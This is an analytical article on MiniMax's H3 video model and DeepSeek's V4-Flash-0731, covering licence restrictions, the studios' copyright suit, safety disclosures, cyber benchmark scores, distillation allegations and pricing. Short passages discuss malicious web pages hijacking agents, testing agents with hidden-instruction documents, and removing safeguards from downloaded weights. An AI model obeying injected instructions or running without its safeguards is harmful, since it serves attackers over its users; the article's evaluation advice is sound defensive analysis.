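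MiniMax still offers H3 through its API in all four territories. It says it can filter requests on its own servers for copyright problems, unsafe content and misuse involving minors, whereas people who download the weights can change the model and run it without those filters. MiniMax says it preferred to release the weights with limits and widen access later instead of waiting until the law was clear everywhere. It describes the exclusions as "not yet" rather than permanent.

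### Developers' objections

Several developers found the release misleading. One wrote that MiniMax had promoted H3 as a major step for the open-model community, then excluded a large part of that community from using it. The developer also asked for a timetable for lifting the restrictions, which MiniMax has not given.

MiniMax's main reply is that people in the excluded territories can apply for a licence. According to the Q&A, the company will review how each applicant intends to use H3 and check for suitable safeguards. But a MiniMax representative told the developer that applicants "will auto get access". If approval is automatic, MiniMax collects applicants' names and promises but doesn't check their safeguards before they start using H3.

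The form also caused trouble for individuals because it requires a company's legal name. A hobbyist asked what someone without a company should enter and got no answer in the discussion. Another developer asked why the form was on Feishu, a Chinese office platform, and MiniMax said it would soon move the form to one of its own domains.

Others doubted that the restrictions could work. One pointed out that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading H3, so only companies that fear the legal risk will comply. The creator of an uncensored version of LTX 2.3, another video model, asked whether the rules would allow an uncensored version of H3 and a public website to host it. Nobody in the discussion answered this question either.

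### The studios' suit against MiniMax

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax on September 16, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025) reported. The suit, filed ten months before H3 came out, concerns Hailuo AI, MiniMax's image and video service. The studios allege that MiniMax trained its models on their films and that Hailuo generates their characters on request. They also say that MiniMax used those characters in its advertising and kept offering the service after they complained in writing.

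By December 2025 the studios still had not filed proof that they had served the complaint on the defendants in China and Singapore. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld told them to explain why he shouldn't dismiss the case, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The studios were trying to serve MiniMax through the Hague Convention, the procedure for delivering court papers abroad.

The Shanghai company that does business as MiniMax and its Singapore co-defendant, Nanonoble, which grants the H3 licence, then asked the judge to dismiss the claims. They argued that the studios had not identified any copying or model development in the United States, and that users, not Nanonoble, choose what each output contains, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble push for dismissal of studios' US copyright case* (2026).

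Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case on May 22, 2026. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the defendants' application to register "MINIMAX" as a US trademark was enough at this stage to give the court jurisdiction over them. The court also found that the complaint identified dozens of characters distinctive enough for copyright to protect them separately from the films. Images that the studios' lawyers had generated with Hailuo made it plausible that the service readily produces infringing pictures, and the advertising supported the claim that MiniMax had encouraged its users to infringe.

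At this stage of the case, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to infringement. The studios still have to prove those facts, so the ruling does not establish that MiniMax broke the law.

Nanonoble responded in June with a counterclaim that the studios must reimburse it for any damages it has to pay them. Hailuo's terms of use require users who break the rules to cover the company's resulting losses. MLex's *Nanonoble says it's shielded from movie studios' US copyright claims* (2026) explains that the studios' lawyers and investigators accepted those terms when they signed in to generate their evidence. If Nanonoble's argument succeeded, copyright owners could hardly test an AI service without undermining their own case. The argument seems weaker against the claims about training, because MiniMax trained its models before the studios' lawyers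 wrote any prompts.

In their answer, the studios asked the court to invalidate the terms, as *Disney seeks to invalidate Hailuo AI's Terms of Use* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported on June 29. MiniMax still described the litigation as ongoing in August. A settlement or a new ruling could also change the licence, so the court's docket is worth checking for anyone whose plans depend on H3.

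MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the company had "no material contingent liabilities" on June 30. A contingent liability is a possible debt that depends on an uncertain event, such as losing a lawsuit. MiniMax has enough money to survive a large award. US law allows up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each wilfully infringed work, so infringing 500 works would cost at most $75 million, and MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets. A court order restricting its service in the United States might hurt more, since 61% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from outside mainland China.

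### Has the licence changed since August?

In late August, MiniMax began selling commercial licences for H3 through Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI, which announced that it was the only official reseller. Comfy said that anyone could download the model and start creating, but that any local commercial use required a paid licence.

This conflicts with the August 5 text, under which a business with less than $20 million in revenue needed no permission. Either MiniMax tightened the terms or Comfy described them too broadly. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), a help page from September 1, makes the second explanation more likely. It says that anyone who runs MiniMax's models locally for commercial work needs a licence, but later says that Music 3 is free for companies below $20 million. The general rule is therefore wrong for at least one model and may be wrong for H3. MiniMax has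 also promised to announce licence changes.

Users should rely on the licence file in the official H3 repository and keep a dated copy. If the file still has the $20 million clause, a small company has a good argument that it owes nothing, though written confirmation from MiniMax would be safer.

Comfy's licences are available worldwide, so companies in the four excluded territories can use them to run H3 locally. The Professional plan has a fixed monthly price and covers up to ten users. The Enterprise plan is an annual agreement with no user limit. Comfy doesn't publish its prices, and neither plan allows customers to sell access to H3 as a service.

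The paid Enterprise plan also includes the undistilled weights that are missing from the public download.

### Three users: Germany, Brazil and the United States

Because Germany is in the EU, H3's standard licence does not allow a hobbyist there to run the model at home and post the clips online, even without earning anything from it. The hobbyist can apply to MiniMax for a licence, but the application form is for companies, so they may want to ask first whether the licence would be valid for a private person. Without a valid licence, the hobbyist would not have permission, although MiniMax is unlikely to sue someone over a few clips.

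The API is simpler. A 15-second clip at 768p costs $1.20 at MiniMax's listed price, and the hobbyist can post it in Germany because the Community License does not cover videos from the API. The hobbyist can also run V4-Flash at home on a computer with enough memory, without asking anyone for permission.

Under the August text, a production studio in Brazil with $3 million in yearly revenue could make advertisements with H3 on its own hardware without paying MiniMax. Brazil is not on the excluded list, and the studio's revenue is far below the limit. The studio would be responsible for any claims over the videos. If it built an H3 tool for its clients, it would also have to show the model's name in the interface and set up the required safeguards.

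The studio's main difficulty is where it can show the advertisement. It could show it on television in São Paulo but not in Lisbon or Miami, and a worldwide online campaign would break the licence. A client may decide to use the advertisement abroad after the studio has delivered it, so the contract should say where the client can show it. Comfy promises full commercial rights to the outputs with a paid licence, and the studio should check that these include showing them in the excluded territories. For a small job, the API is probably cheaper than resolving these questions, since 200 clips would cost $240.

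If a company in the United States uses H3 only through MiniMax's API, MiniMax's platform terms apply instead of the Community License, with its excluded territories and revenue limit. According to Atlas Cloud, customers keep ownership of their inputs and outputs under those terms. The terms also let MiniMax use both to develop and improve its services, which could be a risk for an advertising agency that uploads pictures of a product its client hasn't announced.

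MiniMax also promises to defend API customers against some legal claims over their use of the service, and to pay the resulting judgment or settlement up to a limit. The promise covers patent and copyright claims, but not claims over trademarks or a person's likeness. It doesn't cover claims that arise from the customer's own material. The customer must report a claim promptly and let MiniMax run the defence.

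In one of MiniMax's demonstration clips, H3 animated a web page for a shoe from a photograph of the shoe, with a well-known sportswear site as a style reference. The page showed a legible Nike logo that the prompt had not requested. The logo may have come from the photograph, but under the exceptions above, a company that published such a clip would face a trademark claim without MiniMax's help.

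The American company also needs to know whether its contractors use downloaded weights or the API. If a contractor in Singapore makes a video with downloaded weights under the standard licence, the company can't show it in the United States, but it could show the same video if it were made through the API. Companies that use H3 through another host, such as Atlas Cloud or Comfy's cloud service, need to read that host's terms instead.

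### What the companies published about safety

DeepSeek's model card for V4-Flash-0731 has no safety section. It doesn't report how often the model refuses harmful requests, how easily a malicious web page can take over an agent that reads it, or whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities before release. The closest thing to a safety result is the CyberGym score, which DeepSeek presents as an achievement.

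The Concordia AI assessment that DeepSeek commissioned covers V4-Pro-0813, not V4-Flash-0731. DeepSeek introduced its short-lived policy on withholding weights four months after V4-Flash-0731 became publicly available to download.

MiniMax briefly describes its filters in the H3 model card. Automated moderation checks the text, images and videos that a user submits, and the longer descriptions that H3-Context-IR writes from them. It may block anything that looks unlawful, pornographic or likely to infringe someone's rights. MiniMax says these measures are industry-standard and will block some acceptable requests and miss some bad ones. It gives no error rates, so customers can't tell how often the filters fail.

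The filters appear to protect only the hosted service. The model card describes them under H3-Context-IR, which runs on MiniMax's servers, and none of the main parts of the download is a content filter. People who generate video locally still go through moderation if they send requests to H3-Context-IR, but not if they write the descriptions by hand. The licence requires operators to build, test and review safeguards but sets no performance standard for them.

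MiniMax's *Terms & Policy* links to a public summary of the training data for its language model M3. The EU's AI Act requires such summaries for general-purpose models. A version of the page from before the H3 weights came out lists no summary for H3. If H3 counts as a general-purpose model, excluding Europeans from the weights would not by itself exempt MiniMax, because the Act also covers models offered through an API.

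Government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute also test AI models. An evaluation of "DeepSeek V4" may not cover V4-Flash-0731, however, and results for the April Preview are weak evidence about it because the July retraining changed the model's behaviour so much. The new version could refuse harmful requests more or less often than the old one, and its higher agent scores don't indicate which. Tests through DeepSeek's API may also be affected by server filters that don't come with the downloaded weights.

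A company that wants to use V4-Flash as an agent therefore needs to run its own tests. It can give the agent harmful requests from the company's field and documents with hidden instructions, then count how often the agent obeys. It should also run the agent in an isolated environment, with access only to what the task requires, to limit the damage if the model does something wrong.

### What a CyberGym score of 76.7 means in a free download

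V4-Flash-0731 solved 76.7% of the tasks in CyberGym, which tests work on software vulnerabilities, up from 38.7% for the Preview. In the benchmark's main task, an agent receives a description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. Triggering a flaw is part of an attacker's work, but breaking into a computer takes more than that, and the description makes the task easier than finding an unknown flaw.

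The ability matters most in the days after a software company announces a flaw. Attackers can study the announcement and try to exploit the flaw on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. A model that is good at CyberGym's tasks could leave owners less time to install it.

The 38-point gain over the Preview overstates how much the July release added to what people could download. V4-Pro Preview was already available and had scored 52.7, so the best downloadable DeepSeek model improved by 24 points. But a compressed version of V4-Flash can run on a single desktop computer, so more people can use the ability. All of these scores are DeepSeek's own.

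One argument for publishing such a model is that it helps defenders. The same skill lets a programmer confirm that a reported flaw is real and check that a fix works. Many widely used programs depend on volunteers who can't afford a security team. At launch prices, the example agent session cost about 6 cents, so 1,000 similar sessions would have cost about $60. A hospital or bank can also download the model and use it to examine private code on its own machines, without sending the code to another company.

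Open weights also let researchers test V4-Flash-0731 without DeepSeek's permission, which matters more when the developer has published no safety results of its own.

The main argument against release is that DeepSeek can't take the model back. Downloaded copies still work even though the company no longer offers V4-Flash through its API. If someone discovered that the model was unusually good at a particular kind of attack, DeepSeek could publish a corrected version, but attackers would have no reason to install it. The company also can't see how people use their copies or ban those who misuse them, as it could with API customers.

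People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, and the interest in an uncensored H3 shows that some want to do so openly. A safety test of an open-weight model should therefore include a version without safeguards, since a determined attacker would use one. A high refusal rate in the original model would be reassuring only about ordinary users.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from V4-Flash-0731 depends largely on how fast defenders can fix the security flaws it finds. A well-staffed company can test and install a fix within days. A small hospital with old equipment may take months, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. Cheap access to the model therefore helps the company a great deal but may leave the hospital worse off.

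A benchmark score of 76.7 isn't enough to judge whether the model is too capable for an open release. DeepSeek would also need to show what the model can do without safeguards and how much this adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. It should do this before publishing the weights, because it would have few options if the results were bad afterwards. Nothing in DeepSeek's model card indicates that the company did this.

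The defensive argument is weaker for H3. Open weights let researchers study its failures and make it faster, but generating a fake video doesn't protect anyone from fake videos the way finding a flaw helps a programmer fix it. MiniMax says it can't control what people do with the model after downloading it. Its territorial restrictions discourage careful users in Germany and California but do little to stop someone who intends to break the law with a fake video of a real person.

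## What the releases show about Chinese AI

The July 31 releases added to a debate about why Chinese AI companies were improving so quickly. A Chinese professor credited years of investment, US officials blamed the copying of American models, and Chinese business writers saw a price war between companies under financial pressure.

### "A period of concentrated breakthroughs"

Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, told Liu of the state-run Global Times that the cluster of releases was "no coincidence". In Hu's view, years of work have given Chinese models advantages in performance, openness and cost. China also has a huge market and a broad industrial base in which to use them, and government programmes such as "AI+" make adoption easier. Liu's article also cites the state broadcaster CCTV as reporting that Chinese open models account for 41% of global downloads and that the five most-used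 models on OpenRouter in July were all Chinese.

The shared release date is weak evidence of a breakthrough. DeepSeek had planned to release V4-Flash earlier in July, and MiniMax had already previewed H3 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, as 每日经济新闻 reported. The progress was still real, since V4-Flash-0731 was far better at agent tasks than the Preview, and H3 immediately reached the top of several video rankings.

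### Where the 41% comes from

The download figure matches one that Hugging Face (2026) published on March 17 in a review of the previous year, more than four months before Liu's article used it to describe the present. Hugging Face called it a plurality, meaning the largest share but less than half.

The claim that China leads probably covers only recent models. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (January 2026) makes the same claim but limits it to models less than a year old. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a separate count of popular new models in 2025, in which China had 44.2% and the United States 27.9%. China's lead in new open models therefore looks solid by either count.

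But the lead belongs mostly to Alibaba. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that Alibaba's Qwen models dominated adoption, "with a little help from DeepSeek", and that few people had adopted MiniMax's. In August, Alibaba reported more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's download figures for 2026 were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, although Alibaba may have counted differently.

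Most downloads are also of very small models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about one seven-hundredth of V4-Flash's 284 billion. Automated systems fetch small models repeatedly, which inflates the count. A high download share is good evidence that developers find Chinese models useful to build on, but very weak evidence of whether the best Chinese model is as capable as the best American one.

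### Five Chinese models on OpenRouter

The OpenRouter ranking probably covers one week rather than all of July. *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (宋, 2026) lists the same five models in the same order for July 20 to 26, with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 first at 10.5 trillion tokens and V4-Flash second at 6.37 trillion. CCTV's finance channel also described the list as the latest week's, according to Yicai's *中国产品包揽全球大模型调用量前五* (2026).

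鲁网's *快讯｜小米MiMo大模型调用量登顶全球第一* (2026), published four days before Liu's article, uses the label "July". It lists monthly totals of 31.2 trillion tokens for MiMo and 23.58 trillion for V4-Flash, so MiMo also led over the month.

Price has a large effect on this ranking. A free version of Tencent's Hy3 had led it for the previous two weeks. When that version left OpenRouter, its usage fell by 85% in a week, while the paid version grew more than tenfold and took third place. Many developers had evidently chosen Hy3 at least partly because it was free.

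In 宋's headline, Chinese models had 14.1 times the usage of American ones, but the calculation covers only the models on the top list, which left out about 39% of the week's tokens. According to 鲁网, Chinese models had 63.5% of all usage over 28 days and American models had 35.5%, a ratio of 1.8. American usage was spread over many models that didn't make the list.

The same problem affects a more recent figure. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* that Chinese models in the top ten had nine times the usage of American ones from November 23 to 29. Models outside the top ten accounted for 27% of all tokens. 刘 also points out that OpenRouter records only the traffic that passes through it. Its data exclude companies' own APIs, cloud services, private installations and consumer apps, where American companies have much of their business.

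DeepSeek's October update of V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion tokens that week, nearly 40% of OpenRouter's total and a record for any model. If the traffic had the same mix of tokens as the example agent session, it would have cost customers only about $2.2 million at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, because most of the tokens would be cache hits.

OpenRouter customers used DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash for a large amount of cheap work, but spent much more on Claude for coding. 刘 (2026) reports in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 took 22% of their spending on writing code, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% and V4.1 Flash 5.2%. Across all tasks, V4.1 Flash processed about nine times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 in the week of that report.

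### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese language model trailed the best American one by 18 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in late November, according to 刘. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led, non-Chinese models held the top ten places, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was eleventh. The comparison predates MiniMax's M4, released on December 4.

钛媒体 reported that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, ranked fourth in the summer. The fall from fourth to eleventh suggests American companies have pulled ahead since then, but one company can hold several places in the ranking. The gap in points isn't comparable with July's because Artificial Analysis has since introduced harder tests.

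The gap also depends on the task. On the revised version of Agents' Last Exam, Alibaba's Qwen 4 was within a point of the leader in late November, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 Kimi K3.1 Pro was about four points behind Opus 5.5. In video, H3, Seedance 2.5 and the best Western model were practically tied in voters' preferences in October.

Hu's claim of a performance advantage therefore holds up fairly well for video and for open-weight models as a group, but it is wrong for the strongest language models, which are still American.

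### What US officials allege

The American argument is about distilling rivals' models, in which a company sends many questions to a competitor's model and trains its own on the answers. The company can also have the competitor's model grade answers or write practice tasks. This differs from the on-policy distillation DeepSeek uses to combine its own specialist models.

According to Liu, senior US officials said in July that they would investigate Chinese AI companies over this practice and might sanction them for stealing intellectual property. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the US moves had no factual or legal basis, and that Chinese companies had long invested in fundamental research.

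US Commerce Department officials also raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The US agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly used resellers to get around regional restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but said it forms "the core—not merely a supplement"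 of these companies' strategy.

The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used a number of American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had published the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so it could have used the newer American models only for later updates, after the period the agencies give. This doesn't refute the allegation, but the list needs more explanation before it can show which American models DeepSeek used to train a particular model.

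The agencies also criticize DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for the cost of training V3 because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls this their sharpest criticism. But DeepSeek's V3 report gave the figure as an estimate for the official training run only, excluding earlier research and experiments. People who repeated it as the full cost of building a frontier model were therefore wrong even before the agencies criticized it.

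### The evidence about DeepSeek and MiniMax

Anthropic has published the most specific figures. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| | DeepSeek | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Over 150,000 | Over 13 million |
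| What the company allegedly sought | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Agentic coding and use of tools |
| Models that the US agencies connect to distillation | R1 and V3 | M2 |

MiniMax accounts for nearly 80% of these exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and shared infrastructure, and traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Anthropic was still watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new Claude model, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

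Anthropic is well placed to know what happened on its own servers, but it competes with these companies and argues in the same post that their behaviour strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. The post describes the evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how Anthropic matched accounts to companies.

OpenAI made a similar accusation to a US House committee in February, saying that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The site's account does not include the number of exchanges.

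Even 150,000 exchanges could matter in post-training, which needs much less data than initial training. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, a negligible fraction of the 32 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained V4-Flash. But a few well-chosen answers can teach a model an approach that it then applies to many other problems. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for further training an Alibaba model.

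### Does any of this concern V4-Flash-0731 or H3?

Neither model appears in the allegations against the two companies. Anthropic published its figures two months before DeepSeek released V4-Flash Preview and five months before the July 31 releases.

DeepSeek could still have used Claude's outputs somewhere in V4's development. Each of V4's specialist models began by learning to reproduce good example answers, and DeepSeek has not fully explained where those answers came from. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says in its V4 report that the model graded itself, with a small set of human annotations. Nobody has shown that Claude's grades went into V4, but if they did, the published account leaves out something important.

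The July improvement more likely came from better practice tasks than from copied answers. DeepSeek credits such tasks for the gains of its next model, V4.1 Flash, and a model can learn from tasks that are checked automatically without seeing anyone else's answers. A rival's model could still have helped write the tasks.

The allegations against MiniMax are even less relevant to H3. They concern reasoning and software engineering, and Claude doesn't generate video. Text outputs could have helped MiniMax train the models that write H3's captions, but H3 couldn't have learned from them what a running horse looks like. The Hollywood studios' lawsuit is about copying films, not model outputs.

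Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Its examples included Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan. A US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

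The documents establish that distillation is common, but they are far from showing that it is the main cause of Chinese progress. It isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. AsiaOne notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power.

### A price war

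On the day H3 came out, a 每日经济新闻 headline asked whether the price war between language models was spreading to video. Three days later, 钛媒体 made a harsher argument. It said that Kimi K3 had raised the standard for performance, that DeepSeek had cut the price of cached input to 0.02 yuan per million tokens, and that a company that could match neither, such as MiniMax, would struggle to survive. It argued that MiniMax opened H3's weights mainly because the market forced it to, and that the company hoped outside developers and chipmakers would make up for its lack of a large platform like ByteDance's.

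The analyst Tian Feng disagreed in 每日经济新闻's article, arguing that H3 was cheap because technical innovation had reduced its costs, not because MiniMax was selling at a loss to win customers. MiniMax's explanation of its compressor supports this, but the company has not published H3's running costs.

DeepSeek's pricing doesn't fit a simple price war. It more than doubled the off-peak price of V4-Flash's output 17 days after launch, then made a smaller cut in September with a new model. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and usage still grew by 400%, according to 钛媒体. Chinese companies can evidently charge more when customers value a model enough.

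### MiniMax's shares and the July financing

The case for financial pressure is strongest for MiniMax. It sold shares at HK$165 in its January flotation, and the price reached HK$1,330 in March. Only about 5% of the shares were freely tradable at the time, according to 钛媒体's *不到半年，MiniMax与智谱身价差6000亿港元了*, so a small amount of buying could move the price sharply. By July 7 the share price had fallen to HK$323.80. The article also cites a JPMorgan report in which American investors worried about MiniMax's failed attempt to raise its prices and about DeepSeek's low prices.

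On July 9, early investors became free to sell about 146 million shares, and the share price fell 18% to HK$297.40. Those shares were about 47% of the company, based on the total of about 314 million implied by that day's market value, though 钛媒体 reports 63%.

The next day, MiniMax announced it was raising HK$16 billion. It sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268, a discount of about 10%, for roughly HK$9.5 billion. The other HK$6.5 billion came from interest-free bonds due in 2027, which holders can exchange for shares. Yan Junjie, the founder and chief executive, gave up all pay until MiniMax achieves artificial general intelligence. He also promised shares worth 1% of the company to support open-source work.

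MiniMax's shares rose 13.15% on July 31, taking its market value to HK$80.5 billion. That was still 14% less than on the day early investors became free to sell. H3 may not have caused the whole rise, since 每日经济新闻's headlines that day also reported a 13% jump in South Korean shares, led by chipmakers.

MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, and the July financing added about $2 billion. Its adjusted loss for the first half was $293 million. At that rate, these funds would cover more than five years of losses, or about four if bondholders demand their money back. The losses could grow, since the first-half loss was already larger than the $251 million MiniMax lost in all of 2025. The more immediate pressure came from shareholders who had seen the company lose most of its value since March.

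### What the price cuts did to revenue

MiniMax's revenue was growing very fast before DeepSeek's September cut. It reached $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. In August, MiniMax's sales were running at an annual rate of over $800 million, according to 钛媒体. That is at least $67 million a month, compared with an average of $19 million a month in the first half.

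But MiniMax's gross margin fell from 25.4% in 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services. It was still positive, so MiniMax was not selling below direct cost on average. However, these figures end a month before H3's launch and don't show whether individual products lost money.

When DeepSeek cut its prices on September 10, MiniMax's shares fell 9% and Zhipu's fell 10%. Investors had reason to worry, because developers can switch between Chinese APIs without rebuilding their software. DeepSeek's cut lowered the price of the example agent session by about 28%, and a company that matched it would need almost 40% more usage to earn the same revenue. Caching makes token counts an even less reliable guide to revenue, because DeepSeek charges 50 times as much in yuan for new input as for a cache hit.

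The share prices reflect investors' expectations, not actual sales. The half-year results and the August sales rate both predate the September cut, so they can't show its effect on revenue. In November, OpenRouter usage of MiniMax's new M3.1 Flash rose more than fivefold in a week, but revenue can't be calculated from usage without the discounts and the share of cache hits, which are unknown.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

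The three explanations can all be true because they mostly answer different questions: how good the models are, where their abilities came from, and why the companies sell them so cheaply. DeepSeek could have designed an efficient model, trained it partly on a rival's answers and priced it low to attract developers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes how openness and low prices could reinforce technical progress by bringing in users, whose use helps companies improve their models and attract more users. Hu's account of a large home market fits this well.

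Claude's answers don't show how to build V4-Flash's compressed attention, so distillation of a rival's model can't explain that design or the computation it saves. The model's low price is also unlikely to be just a subsidy from DeepSeek. In December, companies that had no part in training V4-Flash were selling access to it for about what DeepSeek charged at launch, or less for input. Those companies don't have to recover the cost of training, but they must pay for electricity and hardware.

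The best evidence of distillation would be dated records connecting particular outputs to the training of a particular model. A less direct test is whether Chinese progress slows if American companies succeed in blocking access. The US agencies recommended sharing information about suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers those accounts receive. A slowdown soon after access was blocked would support the officials' case, but Washington also announced tighter chip restrictions on November 16, so it would be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

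Testing the price-war explanation would require MiniMax to publish H3's margin separately. A healthy margin at 0.8 yuan per second would support Tian, and a heavy loss would support the business writers.

The strongest claims on each side conflict. Hu told Liu that Chinese companies follow a path of independent innovation, while the US agencies say that copying American models is the core of those companies' work. DeepSeek could settle much of this dispute for V4-Flash by disclosing where it got the example answers it used to train its specialists.
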